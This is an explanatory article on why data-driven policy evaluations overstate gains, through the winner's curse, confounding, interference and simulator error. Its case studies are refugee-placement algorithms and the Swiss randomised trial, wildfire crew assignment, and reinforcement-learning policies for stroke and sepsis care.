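Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that such gains can be entirely spurious. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 scored the policy with the same model that had produced it. Boussioux's study of fire crews, published elsewhere, did the same.

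Twenty-five of the 53 papers defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing the stability of its estimates. Only nine gave confidence intervals, and none of those intervals allowed for the effect of optimisation. The survey was limited to papers from a single journal that claimed an improvement in their abstracts, so it can't establish how common the practice is elsewhere.

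The researchers then built an artificial version of the US placement problem with 43 locations. They based the refugees' characteristics and the locations' sizes on the figures published in 2018. Each refugee's chance of employment was half a personal score plus half a location score, so there were no synergies between refugees and locations to exploit.

Suppose Amina has a personal score of 0.6 and Daniel 0.2, and town X has a location score of 0.4 and town Y 0.2. If Amina goes to X and Daniel to Y, their chances of employment are 0.5 and 0.2. If they swap, the chances are 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 0.7 either way. As long as every location fills all its places, no policy can raise the expected employment rate.

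Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, used them to place 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. With boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, model-based evaluation produced false gains of around 60 percent. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. Importance weighting gave estimates centred on zero, but they varied so much that an agency with a single dataset could have learned little from them.

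Narges Ahani and colleagues, who developed another placement algorithm, had checked their results by retraining the model on many resampled versions of the same data. In the simulation, this check reduced the false gain from boosted trees, but the gain remained large. The check didn't reduce the false gain from one of the other models, a form of regression.

The simulation shows that the method can estimate a large gain where there is none. The simulation's designers acknowledge that it doesn't show the 2018 algorithm fails, since real refugees and towns may have the synergies that the simulation excludes.

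### Why the usual safeguards fail

Analysts who use model-based evaluation tend to defend it in one of four ways. They may say that the model is accurate on new data, that past officials assigned people at random, that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, or that they used separate data to choose and score the policy. To see why none of these is enough, it helps to write out the bias:

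bias = average of [f(sᵢ, proposed action) − true expected result]

An accuracy test measures the model's errors for actions that officials took, but the bias depends on its errors for actions that the new policy would take, which may be rare in the records. A model can therefore have small errors overall and large errors for the placements that the optimiser selects.

Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example like the following, in which the numbers are invented. The benefit of a job programme rises steadily with its intensity, reaching 100 at 99 percent of the maximum intensity, then falls to zero at the maximum. An agency has assigned intensities at random and has unlimited records. A straight line through zero fits the records well, with a typical error of about 6. But the line is highest at the maximum intensity, so the optimiser chooses the maximum, where the predicted benefit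 is 99.5 and the actual benefit is zero.

In this example the model is accurate and past assignment was random. Sample splitting doesn't help either, because fitting a second set of records would give the same line. The error comes from using a straight line, and a more flexible model could capture the collapse.

Flexible models have a different weakness. To avoid fitting noise, analysts use *regularisation*, which pulls a model's estimates towards zero or towards simpler patterns. Suppose that nearly all past refugees went to town B and the rest to town A, and that each standard deviation of language score raises employment by 10 points in both towns. With so few records from A, the analyst can hardly tell whether the score matters in both towns or only in B. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, divides the effect between these two possibilities, giving the score an effect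 of 5 points in both towns and another 5 in B.

The resulting model is accurate for B, where nearly all the test cases are. For a refugee whose language score is one standard deviation below average, it predicts a disadvantage of 10 points in B but only 5 in A. The optimiser therefore picks A for a predicted gain of 5 points, although moving the refugee makes no difference. Over all refugees, the false gain averages about 2 points. All four defences apply here. The model could have represented the truth, and a second model fitted to separate records would split the effect in the same way.

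With enough refugees in town A, the ambiguity would disappear. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the danger is greatest with what they call "medium data", where an agency has enough records to fit a model that passes the usual tests but too few to check the model by weighting. They put the US refugee data, roughly 30,000 records spread over dozens of locations, in this category.

### The reply, and how much it settles

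Bastani's group sent its critique to the algorithm's developers before publishing it. The developers responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-estimates the US gains using importance weighting and doubly robust methods. The developers treat past placements of refugees without ties as effectively random, based on tests of the data and conversations with the agency.

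The table gives some of their estimates, in percentage points above an actual employment rate of about 34 percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version | Model's own prediction | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models and placements | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 models, small locations grouped together | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
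| New models, everyone placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New models, people placed as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| New models, everyone placed at once, small locations grouped together | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues report 30 estimates, three for each of ten versions. All are positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the intervals include zero, and a seventh starts almost exactly at zero. The third estimator is a variant of the doubly robust one that calculates its weights from how often actual and proposed placements matched in each location. It gave narrower intervals, none of which included zero.

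These results are evidence against the view that the US forecast was merely an artefact. If the true gain were zero, estimates based on actual outcomes should be near zero, and most are well above it. The models' own predictions are also not consistently higher than the other estimates. But the 30 estimates are far from independent, because they largely reuse the same refugees. If the refugees whose actual placements matched the algorithm's choices did unusually well by chance, many of the estimates would be too high.

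For the placements proposed in 2018, the intervals from both standard methods include zero and the 13-point gain the model predicted. These intervals account only for the randomness in where past refugees went. They treat the refugees and the fitted model as fixed, so they are little help in judging whether next year's arrivals would benefit as much. The reply did not re-examine the Swiss forecast.

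The reply doesn't show that model-based evaluation is a reliable method, either. The US predictions look reasonable, but the researchers could establish this only with other methods. They suggest that regularisation may have flattened the real differences between locations, so the models underestimated the gains from good matches. In the two-town example, regularisation does the opposite and produces a synergy that doesn't exist. An official who sees only the model's prediction can't tell which has happened.

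### Looking for a gain that the agency can demonstrate

A more cautious approach is to choose a policy with its later evaluation in mind. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, start from the importance-weighted estimate of a policy's gain over the past policy:

estimated gain = average of rᵢ × (wᵢ − 1)

If the new policy leaves someone's chances of each action unchanged, that person's weight is 1 and the term is zero, so they add neither gain nor noise to the estimate. The estimate becomes noisier as the policy departs further from past practice.

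Their method, *inference-aware policy optimisation*, therefore considers both the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. A z-score of about 2 is a common threshold for statistical significance. Suppose an ambitious placement policy has an expected gain of 10 points and a standard error of 7, while a cautious one has an expected gain of 6 points and a standard error of 2.5. Their z-scores are 1.4 and 2.4. The ambitious policy may well be better, but the agency is much more likely to be able to show that the cautious one works.

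The computer first fits a predictive model to one part of the records. It then works out a range of policies, from the one with the highest expected z-score to the one with the highest expected gain. Within this range, policies with a higher expected gain have a lower expected z-score. Officials choose a policy from the range, and analysts score it by importance weighting on records whose outcomes did not influence the choice. Errors in the model may lead to a poor policy, but they won't inflate its score.

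The cautious policies stay close to past practice. They might raise someone's chance of going to a certain town from 50 to 70 percent rather than to 100 percent. They depart from past practice most where the model predicts a big difference between actions and where results vary little. Bastani and colleagues also show how to calculate in advance whether the test records could be used to demonstrate an improvement from any policy at all, which could save an agency from a pointless evaluation.

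The method has worked well in simulations, but officials who use it must give up some of the expected gain in return for stronger evidence and accept a policy that is partly random. Like importance weighting, it doesn't work for an agency that has always followed a fixed rule.

### The Swiss trial

From January 2020 to June 2023, Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration ran a randomised trial of GeoMatch, a refugee placement tool based on the 2018 algorithm. In September 2026, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues published *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, which reported results for the first 2,000 cases with complete data. A case was a single refugee or a family.

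A computer randomly assigned half the cases a recommendation for the canton that the algorithm chose to maximise employment, and the other half a recommendation for a canton drawn at random within the official quotas, much as under the usual procedure. Placement officers made the final decision, and neither they nor the refugees knew where the recommendation came from. Each group had its own identical set of places, so the groups didn't compete for them, and neither could do better by having more people sent to cantons with stronger labour markets.

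The main outcome was the share of months that adults worked during their first three years. It was 22.3 percent in the comparison group and 2.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 4.33, which only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted individuals instead of cases, the gain was 1.95 points and the interval ran from −0.10 to 4.01.

The difference between the groups grew over time. In the 36th month, 47.7 percent of cases in the comparison group had at least one adult in work, and the algorithm group was 5.2 percentage points higher (1.1 to 9.3). This is stronger evidence of a benefit, although the researchers had not specified the measure in their analysis plan. They registered the plan in 2023, after the trial had started but before they received the employment data.

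Nearly all the benefit came from refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, for whom the gain in months worked was 3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7). The researchers found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021. They suggest that the pandemic disrupted the patterns the models had learned from earlier years, which is consistent with the model's ranking of the better cantons having almost no relation to actual employment in the early period. But the researchers had not planned the comparison between periods, and the evidence for a difference is moderate, with a p-value of 0.039 with statistical adjustments and 0.070 without them.

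In 2018 the models had predicted that Swiss employment would rise by 11 points. The closest figure from the trial is the gain in individual employment in the 36th month, which was 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5), or about 40 percent of the forecast. The winner's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial also differed from the forecast in other ways:

- Quotas kept each canton's mix of national groups fixed, so the algorithm could not send more members of a group to cantons where that group does well.
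- It had to place cases as they arrived, with only half of the available places to choose from.
- It had less information about each refugee.
- Far more refugees found work without its help, about 45 percent in the comparison group against 15 percent in the 2018 study.

A fairer comparison uses predictions for the placements that officers actually made. For 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months worked, and the actual gain in the trial was 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for the earlier years, but little or none appeared. The clearest failure of the model's predictions in this trial coincided with a change in the economy, which can make predictions inaccurate even without a winner's curse.

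Because the tool is cheap to run, even a small benefit could justify it. Bansak and colleagues estimate that it costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and saves the government about 1,300 francs net. The calculation excludes development costs and relies on the 1.95-point estimate, whose interval includes zero.

The Swiss trial is the first of its kind, as far as the researchers know. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), posted on November 24, reviews 181 publications and cites a randomised trial as evidence that matching improves employment within existing quotas. Hainmueller co-led the Swiss trial and was an author of the 2018 paper, so the review is not independent confirmation.

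### Objections to the predictors and the goal

The migration agency let the Swiss model use only gender, age, marital status, the number of people in the case, time of arrival, nationality and native language. The agency's register had no data on education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language. A surgeon and a farm worker who matched on the permitted facts would therefore get the same predictions.

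The researchers see this as a reason to expect larger gains from a better model. It is also a fairness problem, because nationality and gender stand in for skills that officials could have asked about. A poor placement is also hard to leave, because Swiss law restricts moves between cantons. Only 5.4 percent of cases in the comparison group included someone who moved to another canton within three years.

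The agency also chose the goal, which was the share of months worked in the first three years. A month of washing dishes counts as much as a month of nursing, and the register contains no wages. The goal also leaves out health, friendships and whether people like where they live. Swiss placement rules already ignored refugees' preferences except in special cases, such as close family ties or medical needs, and the algorithm didn't change this. The 2018 paper had suggested giving weight to preferences if governments collected them.

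Even when the goal is employment, the choice of canton can depend on how the algorithm combines the predictions for a family. The Swiss agency asked for the average across adults, whereas the 2018 algorithm used the chance that at least one person would find work. Suppose a couple's chances are 50 and 10 percent in one canton and 30 and 32 percent in another. The second canton has the higher average, at 31 percent compared with 30, but the chance that at least one of them finds work is higher in the first, at 55 percent compared with about 52.

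An average gain can also hide losses for some refugees. When places are limited, giving one refugee a place in a promising canton may mean sending another elsewhere. The trial compared whole groups, so it can't show which refugees, if any, would have done better under the old system.

Placement officers could override recommendations but rarely did, following 96.5 percent of the algorithm's and 97.3 percent of the random ones. Many of the exceptions involved family ties or medical needs. Overrides therefore protected some people with such circumstances, but there is no sign that they helped to tell good job matches from bad ones.

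## When records hide the reasons for past decisions

The Swiss trial could compare its two groups directly because a computer had assigned refugees to them at random. Fire managers instead send the most crews to the fires that look worst, and those fires also tend to grow the most. In a direct comparison, fires with more crews will therefore show more growth.

This distortion, called *confounding*, arises when something influenced both the past decision and its result, as the danger of a fire did here. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove it. Reweighting and predictive models remove it only if the records describe the danger well enough.

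### Why crews seem to make fires grow

Boussioux faced this problem when building the fire-growth model behind the crew-assignment tool. The data are 8,336 daily observations of US wildfires from 2015 to 2024, excluding 2019 because its records were inconsistent. A simple regression on these data slopes upwards, as if each extra crew made a fire grow faster.

The study corrects for this with *double machine learning*, which takes its name from the two predictive models it starts with:

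1. One model predicts how much each fire will grow by the next day from its size, recent growth, weather, terrain and fuel, ignoring the crews.
2. Another predicts how many crews managers would send to a fire like that.
3. The analyst subtracts both predictions from what actually happened and studies how the leftovers are related.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models expect a fire on damp ground to get 2 crews and grow by 100 acres, and a fire in high wind to get 10 crews and grow by 1,000. The damp fire actually gets 3 crews and grows by 80 acres, while the windy one gets 8 crews and grows by 1,060. In the raw figures, the fire with more crews grew far more. But the damp fire had 1 crew more than expected and grew 20 acres less, and the windy fire had 2 fewer and grew 60 acres more. In the simplest version of the method, the effect of a crew is

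sum of (extra crews × extra growth) / sum of (extra crews)²

which is (−20 − 120) / (1 + 4) = −28 acres per crew.

The predictions for each fire come from models fitted to other fires, so the models can't memorise its result. In the data from 2023 and 2024, which the researchers held back for testing, recorded conditions explained about 65 percent of the variation in crew numbers but only 30 percent of the variation in fire growth.

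With this correction, the average curve slopes downwards, and each additional crew helps less than the one before. However, the researchers required the final model never to predict more growth from more crews, so the data could affect how steep the curve was but could not make it slope upwards.

The researchers also combined four versions of the model, each using more information than the last. For each fire on each day, they left out any version whose curve was flat, meaning that crews made less than one acre of difference, unless all four were flat. The version with the least information was flat for 3 percent of fires, and the version with the most was flat for 38 percent. The researchers attributed the flat curves to the way the software picks variables when there are many of them. That may be right, but dropping the versions that find no effect pushes the average away from zero.

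### What the correction assumes

Double machine learning needs three assumptions, which Boussioux states openly and which the data cannot confirm.

The most demanding assumption is that, among fires with the same recorded conditions, nothing else influenced both the number of crews and the growth of the fire. If a manager sends extra crews because she expects the wind to turn, and the records don't show why, crews will look less useful than they are. The researchers worked with the US Forest Service to choose their long list of recorded conditions, so that such gaps would be less likely.

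The study also requires overlap. It measures savings against having no crews at all, so the records must include examples of how each kind of fire grows when nobody fights it. Such examples are probably rare for large, fast fires.

The third assumption is that "five crews" means the same thing in the records as in the plan. The tool assigns hotshot crews, elite teams of about 18 to 25 people. Because the records mix many kinds of staff and equipment, the researchers divided the total number of people on each fire by 63, the average increase in staff when one more hotshot crew arrived. Each crew in the plan therefore has the effect of 63 people, which may be an overestimate if the other staff don't arrive with it.

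The choice of records also matters. The researchers removed days on which a fire grew by more than about 4,000 acres, the top 15 percent, and they say the model does not describe extreme fires, which do much of the harm. They also removed days without growth, cut off each fire's record after its first such day, and dropped sequences of seven days or more. A fire that crews have stopped doesn't grow, so these filters may have removed some of the crews' clearest successes.

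### Acres saved on paper

Under the fitted model, the optimised plan saves 332,109 acres over the summers of 2023 and 2024 compared with sending no crews. The best of four simple rules, which sends crews wherever the model predicts the largest immediate benefit, saves about 170,000. A rule that favours the largest fires saves about 107,000.

These figures come from the same fitted model used to choose the plan, so the winner's curse may inflate them. The researchers also gave the planner the time and place of each fire and the weather in advance, and they call the result a best case. They compared the plan with a rule that favours large fires, not with what dispatchers actually did. They chose this rule as a stand-in because fire size was the main predictor of past assignments.

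Even the optimised savings are only 4.3 percent of the area the model expects to burn without crews in 2023, and 2.1 percent in 2024. One reason may be that the plan has only 112 crews for the whole country. Another may be that remaining confounding makes crews look less effective than they are.

### An improvement that came from the patients' condition

Medical researchers have studied confounding in learned policies more closely than fire researchers have. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The learned policy chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

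The reward was based on each patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee tried five kinds of RL algorithm and 14 versions of the reward, and examined one algorithm in detail. Under a standard reward, its policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability changes the reward by 0.167, so even the larger gain was only about 6 percent of a point. Still, the low p-value could have persuaded many readers that the gain was real.

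Sicker patients got more intensive treatment and also had worse outcomes, so Rhee suspected that the reward was largely measuring how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee predicted each patient's disability from facts known before treatment, then scored the difference:

adjusted reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

A patient who ended at 3 when the model predicted 4 now gets a positive score. One who ended at 2 when the model predicted 1 gets a negative score, even though she is healthier than the first patient. When Rhee adjusted the early penalty in the same way, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

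In theory, the adjustment should not have changed the advantage. The prediction depends only on the patients, and both policies treat the same patients, so subtracting it shifts both values by the same amount. The drop therefore suggests that the original evaluation had failed to separate the effects of severity and treatment, although severity was in the data. The drop could also have other causes, because each reward led to a newly trained policy and the adjusted formula left out a bonus for good recovery and an extra penalty for death. A second test, which used disability after one year, is a cleaner comparison because the final rewards differed only in the subtraction. In that test, the advantage fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843).

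The usual sensitivity check, the *E-value*, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to fully account for the result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was about 18, which seems very reassuring, but the check covers only factors missing from the records. Severity was recorded, and it entered the analysis through the reward.

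The E-value of 18 is also misleadingly high. Rhee used a non-standard conversion that divides the gain by its standard error, so even a tiny gain can produce a large E-value if there are enough patients. The conventional method divides the gain by how much outcomes vary from patient to patient. If that variation is around 0.3, the E-value is only about 1.2, and even a weak hidden factor could explain the result.

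Rhee estimates that the adjustment might remove up to 27 percent of a real benefit, which would still leave a gain of less than 3 percent of a disability point. These hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, so the study doesn't show that RL is useless for stroke care in general.

### Six checks

Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for learned treatment policies:

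| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| Compare the learning algorithm's own estimate of its value with fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the former if it is at least twice as high | It was 5 to 131 times as high |
| Require an effective sample size of at least 10 percent of the records before using importance weighting | 0.21 percent under the standard reward |
| Calculate an E-value for unrecorded factors | About 18 for the strongest result |
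| Remove the predicted outcome from the reward | The gain was no longer distinguishable from zero |
| Try methods that don't use RL | One showed the effect shrinking by 75 to 90 percent after adjustment, and another found no significant reduction in repeat strokes |
| See whether the result holds across subgroups | A difference by severity remained but was exploratory, and a difference between hospitals disappeared |

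A fire agency could easily adapt the fourth check by scoring the acres burned against the acres predicted when the fire began. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. Rhee applied it to three widely cited medical papers and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or any of the last three checks.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, one of those three papers introduced the *AI Clinician*, an RL policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it on intensive-care records to maximise 90-day survival, and used importance weighting to estimate that it would do better than doctors.

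Three of the developers had already helped document the weaknesses of this kind of evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar policy on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. On average, only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatment that the policy recommended throughout. Those patients stayed in intensive care for less than a third of the usual time.

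With one common form of weighting, a policy of never giving either treatment seemed best because the patients who had received neither were less ill. A popular graphical check also failed. Death rates were lowest where doctors had given doses close to the policy's recommendations, but the graph had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random.

After the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter and colleagues reported that a no-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that, with weighting, a no-drug policy's score is based on the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician couldn't be benefiting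 from the same bias, because it recommended higher doses of the blood-pressure drugs than doctors gave.

The reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's advice were as ill as the rest. The survival estimate depends on this. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, because they had tested it only on past records.

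A simulation can show how a policy with a good score performs in use. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes one by Oberst and Sontag, in which importance weighting and a fitted model both overestimated a sepsis policy's performance. The policy did badly when the researchers ran it on the simulated patients.

Later work examined whether such policies carry over to other settings. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where much of the crucial sepsis treatment takes place. According to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025), late diagnosis and large differences in treatment limited its usefulness there.

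*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tested a newer sepsis method on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The researchers reused the reward model but trained new policies, so they did not test whether a finished policy works in a new hospital. The Amsterdam data also lacked a score for patients' other illnesses, a likely confounder. According to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), it was still unclear as of October 2026 whether such systems would improve doctors' decisions in practice.

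### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

An analyst cannot prove from the records alone that they include every confounder, but can ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

A common approach limits how far the hidden factor could have shifted the odds of a past decision. If the records suggest that officials took an action with probability b, and the true probability given everything they knew was b*, the assumption is

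1/Γ ≤ [b* / (1 − b*)] / [b / (1 − b)] ≤ Γ

Γ (capital gamma) is 1 if there is no hidden confounding. A value of 2 means that what officials knew but did not record could have doubled or halved the odds of a given decision.

In the earlier example, managers let 100 of 1,000 similar fires burn and 80 of those ended well, so the estimated success rate for letting every fire burn was 80 percent. That estimate would be too high if managers could sense which fires were dangerous and let fewer of them burn. With Γ = 2, the worst case is that 380 of the 1,000 fires would have ended badly if left alone, and managers let 20 of these burn (about 5 percent), compared with 80 of the other 620 (13 percent). The true success rate would then be 62 percent. In the best case, where managers were unlucky or had poor judgement, it would be 89 percent.

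If the current policy succeeds 70 percent of the time, the let-burn policy could be better or worse. Its apparent advantage holds only while Γ is below about 1.56. This break-even value, the *design sensitivity*, measures how much hidden judgement it would take to reverse the recommendation. These figures don't account for chance error, which would widen the range.

An analyst can't determine the right value of Γ from the records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that policymakers choose it based on their prior beliefs about the confounding. For fires, an analyst could ask managers what information they consider that isn't in the database, and how often it changes their decisions. If the range is too wide to be useful, the agency needs to start recording that information, because another thousand records without it would barely narrow the range.

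### How the range grows over many decisions

Hidden confounding becomes much more serious when a policy makes a series of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with an example in which the actions have no effect.

In a forest version of their example, half of all forests are damp and are never harmed, whatever managers do. The other half are dry and always suffer serious damage. The records don't include whether a forest is damp. Managers let each fire burn with probability 59 percent in damp forests and 41 percent in dry ones. This corresponds to Γ = 2 in their version of the model, where Γ compares two cases with different hidden factors. The true success rate of letting every fire burn is 50 percent.

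Among forests where managers let the first fire burn, 59 percent are damp. Among those where managers let all of the first ten fires burn, damp forests outnumber dry ones by 32 to 1, so the estimated success rate of letting every fire burn is 97 percent. After 20 fires, it is 99.9 percent. No amount of data would correct this error, and a policy of suppressing every fire would look disastrous for the same reason.

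Namkoong and colleagues therefore calculate useful bounds only for cases in which a hidden factor affected a single decision. They argue that in sepsis care, unrecorded illnesses might influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but staff follow standard procedures after that. In a simulation, their bounds could still show that giving antibiotics was better until Γ reached 5.6, while a simpler method could no longer do so at 1.75. They also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions. The assumption that a hidden factor affected only one decision would be hard to defend for a forest, where managers use their own judgement on every new fire.

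Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden factors to affect every decision, as long as past actions don't influence those factors. A gust of wind that only the manager noticed would meet this condition, but unrecorded fuel on the forest floor would not, because putting out earlier fires lets it build up. Under this condition, their method avoids multiplying the uncertainty from one decision to the next and gives the narrowest range that the data and assumptions permit. They warn that if past actions do influence the hidden factors, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely so over an endless series of decisions.

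Their experiments used very small artificial problems, including a grid of nine squares. They recommend using the bounds to help decide whether more data or a randomised trial would be worthwhile, not to replace either.

### When a crew leaves another fire

Researchers call it *interference* when a decision in one case affects the result in another. Interference undermines nearly all these methods. Because of it, a policy can look good in every individual case and still fail as a whole.

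Suppose two similar fires share two crews, and each fire grows by 320 acres with no crew, 200 with one and 150 with two. Sending one crew to each fire limits total growth to 400 acres, while sending both crews to the same fire results in 470. An evaluation that considers one fire at a time would still favor sending two crews, because that holds the fire's growth to 150 acres. Even with perfect records of how crews affect single fires, an analyst would miss this problem without also counting the crews.

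The optimiser in the fire-crew study allows for travel and rest, and it never assigns a crew to two places at once. But the model of fire growth predicts each fire's growth only from that fire's conditions and crews. If a neighbouring fire had taken the available aircraft, for example, the model would wrongly attribute the resulting growth to something else. Boussioux acknowledges that such interference may remain in the estimates.

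One remedy is to treat a whole region's fire season as a single case, so that most of the competition for crews happens within a case. But the mainland United States has only nine regions for coordinating firefighters, so nine years of data contain only 81 cases, and these aren't independent because regions lend each other crews.

### When the records come from a different time

The date of a decision can be a confounder. Suppose an agency let half of its 500 fires burn in a wet decade, when 90 percent ended well whatever managers did. In the next decade, which was dry, it let only a tenth of 500 fires burn, and 60 percent ended well whatever managers did. Pooling the records gives a success rate of 85 percent for fires left to burn and 71 percent for fires that crews fought, although the choice made no difference in either decade.

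Comparing fires only within the same decade would remove the false advantage, but the dry decade has just 50 let-burn fires to learn from. Rhee similarly used only patients admitted after the guidelines changed, which excluded about two-thirds of the registry.

Testing a model on later years is useful, but it can miss errors that arise only when an agency changes how it makes decisions. The fire-crew model predicted fire growth in 2023 and 2024 about as well as in earlier years, but managers were still assigning crews in the usual way. Since the full-suppression orders of 2026, crews may be going to fires that managers would once have left alone, leaving fewer for other fires. A model of past dispatching would then misjudge how many crews each fire gets, even if a crew still has the same effect on any given fire.

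## Firefighting policies learned in simulators

A simulator can generate fires under policies nobody has tried, so testing a policy in one doesn't require overlap with past decisions, but the simulated fires may not behave like real ones.

### What a wildfire simulator contains

McGregor and colleagues studied the Deschutes National Forest using a simulator that joins several older programs. A companion paper, *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017), gives further details.

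| Part | What it does | Where its numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ignitions | Places lightning strikes on the map | Historical strikes |
| Weather | Supplies wind, temperature, humidity and rain | Random draws from 25 years of local observations |
| Spread | Moves the fire across the map, using a program called FARSITE | Spread formulas, with data on fuel, terrain and weather |
| Suppression | Estimates how long the fire lasts and what fighting it costs | A statistical model of how crews contained large fires |
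| Regrowth and harvest | Grows trees and fuel, and picks timber to cut | A Forest Service growth model and current forestry rules |

FARSITE and many other simulators calculate a fire's speed with a formula that Richard Rothermel published in 1972:

speed = I ξ (1 + Φw + Φs) / (ρ ε Q)

The top of the fraction is the heat that reaches the fuel ahead of the flames. I is the rate at which the fire releases heat, ξ is the share that reaches unburned fuel, and Φw and Φs are the increases due to wind and slope. The bottom is the heat needed to ignite that fuel. On flat ground, a wind factor Φw of 4 makes a fire spread five times as fast as in still air.

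Each source of numbers has its limits. Duff, Cawson and colleagues point out that the spread formulas in fast simulators come mostly from experimental fires, which people rarely light in the hot, windy weather that produces disasters. A simulator that draws its weather from the past 25 years can reorder those days but can't produce a day hotter than any of them. According to *Wildfire risk to United States cultural resources*, FSim, the Forest Service's national fire simulator, leaves out projected changes in climate because its developers calibrated it to historical fire weather.

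Confounding, which affected Boussioux's fire-crew data, can also affect any part of a simulator that is fitted to records, such as the model of how crews contain fires.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy's value, given the size of its errors at each step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can be written as

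|V − V̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

V is the policy's true value, V̂ is its value in the simulator, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest error in the reward for a single step. δ is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured by *total variation distance*, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes. If a fire has a 5 percent chance of escaping and the simulator uses 4 percent, this distance is 0.01.

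Suppose the simulator gets every reward right, δ is never more than 0.01, and γ is 0.99. The lemma then allows an error of

0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99

The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing.

Part of the problem is the usual proof, which lets the simulator misplace another 1 percent of the probability at every step without limit. After 200 steps it would have misplaced twice as much probability as there is. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a tighter limit:

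|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the example, the limit falls from 99 to about 49.7. Over a century without discounting, the same approach gives a limit of about 37 out of 100.

No formula based on the same information can give a tighter limit, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In a forest version of that case, a healthy forest earns 1 point a year. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fire so severe that the forest never earns anything again, but the simulator leaves such fires out. The forest is worth 100 points in the simulator, but its true value is about 50.3. An agency could easily miss this error. If the severe fires need weather that occurs in one year out of 100, there is a 78 percent chance that 25 years of observations contain none of it.

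The limit for a policy optimised in the simulator is twice as large, because the simulator may score that policy too high and the best one too low. In the example, the chosen policy could be up to 99.5 points out of 100 worse than the best one.

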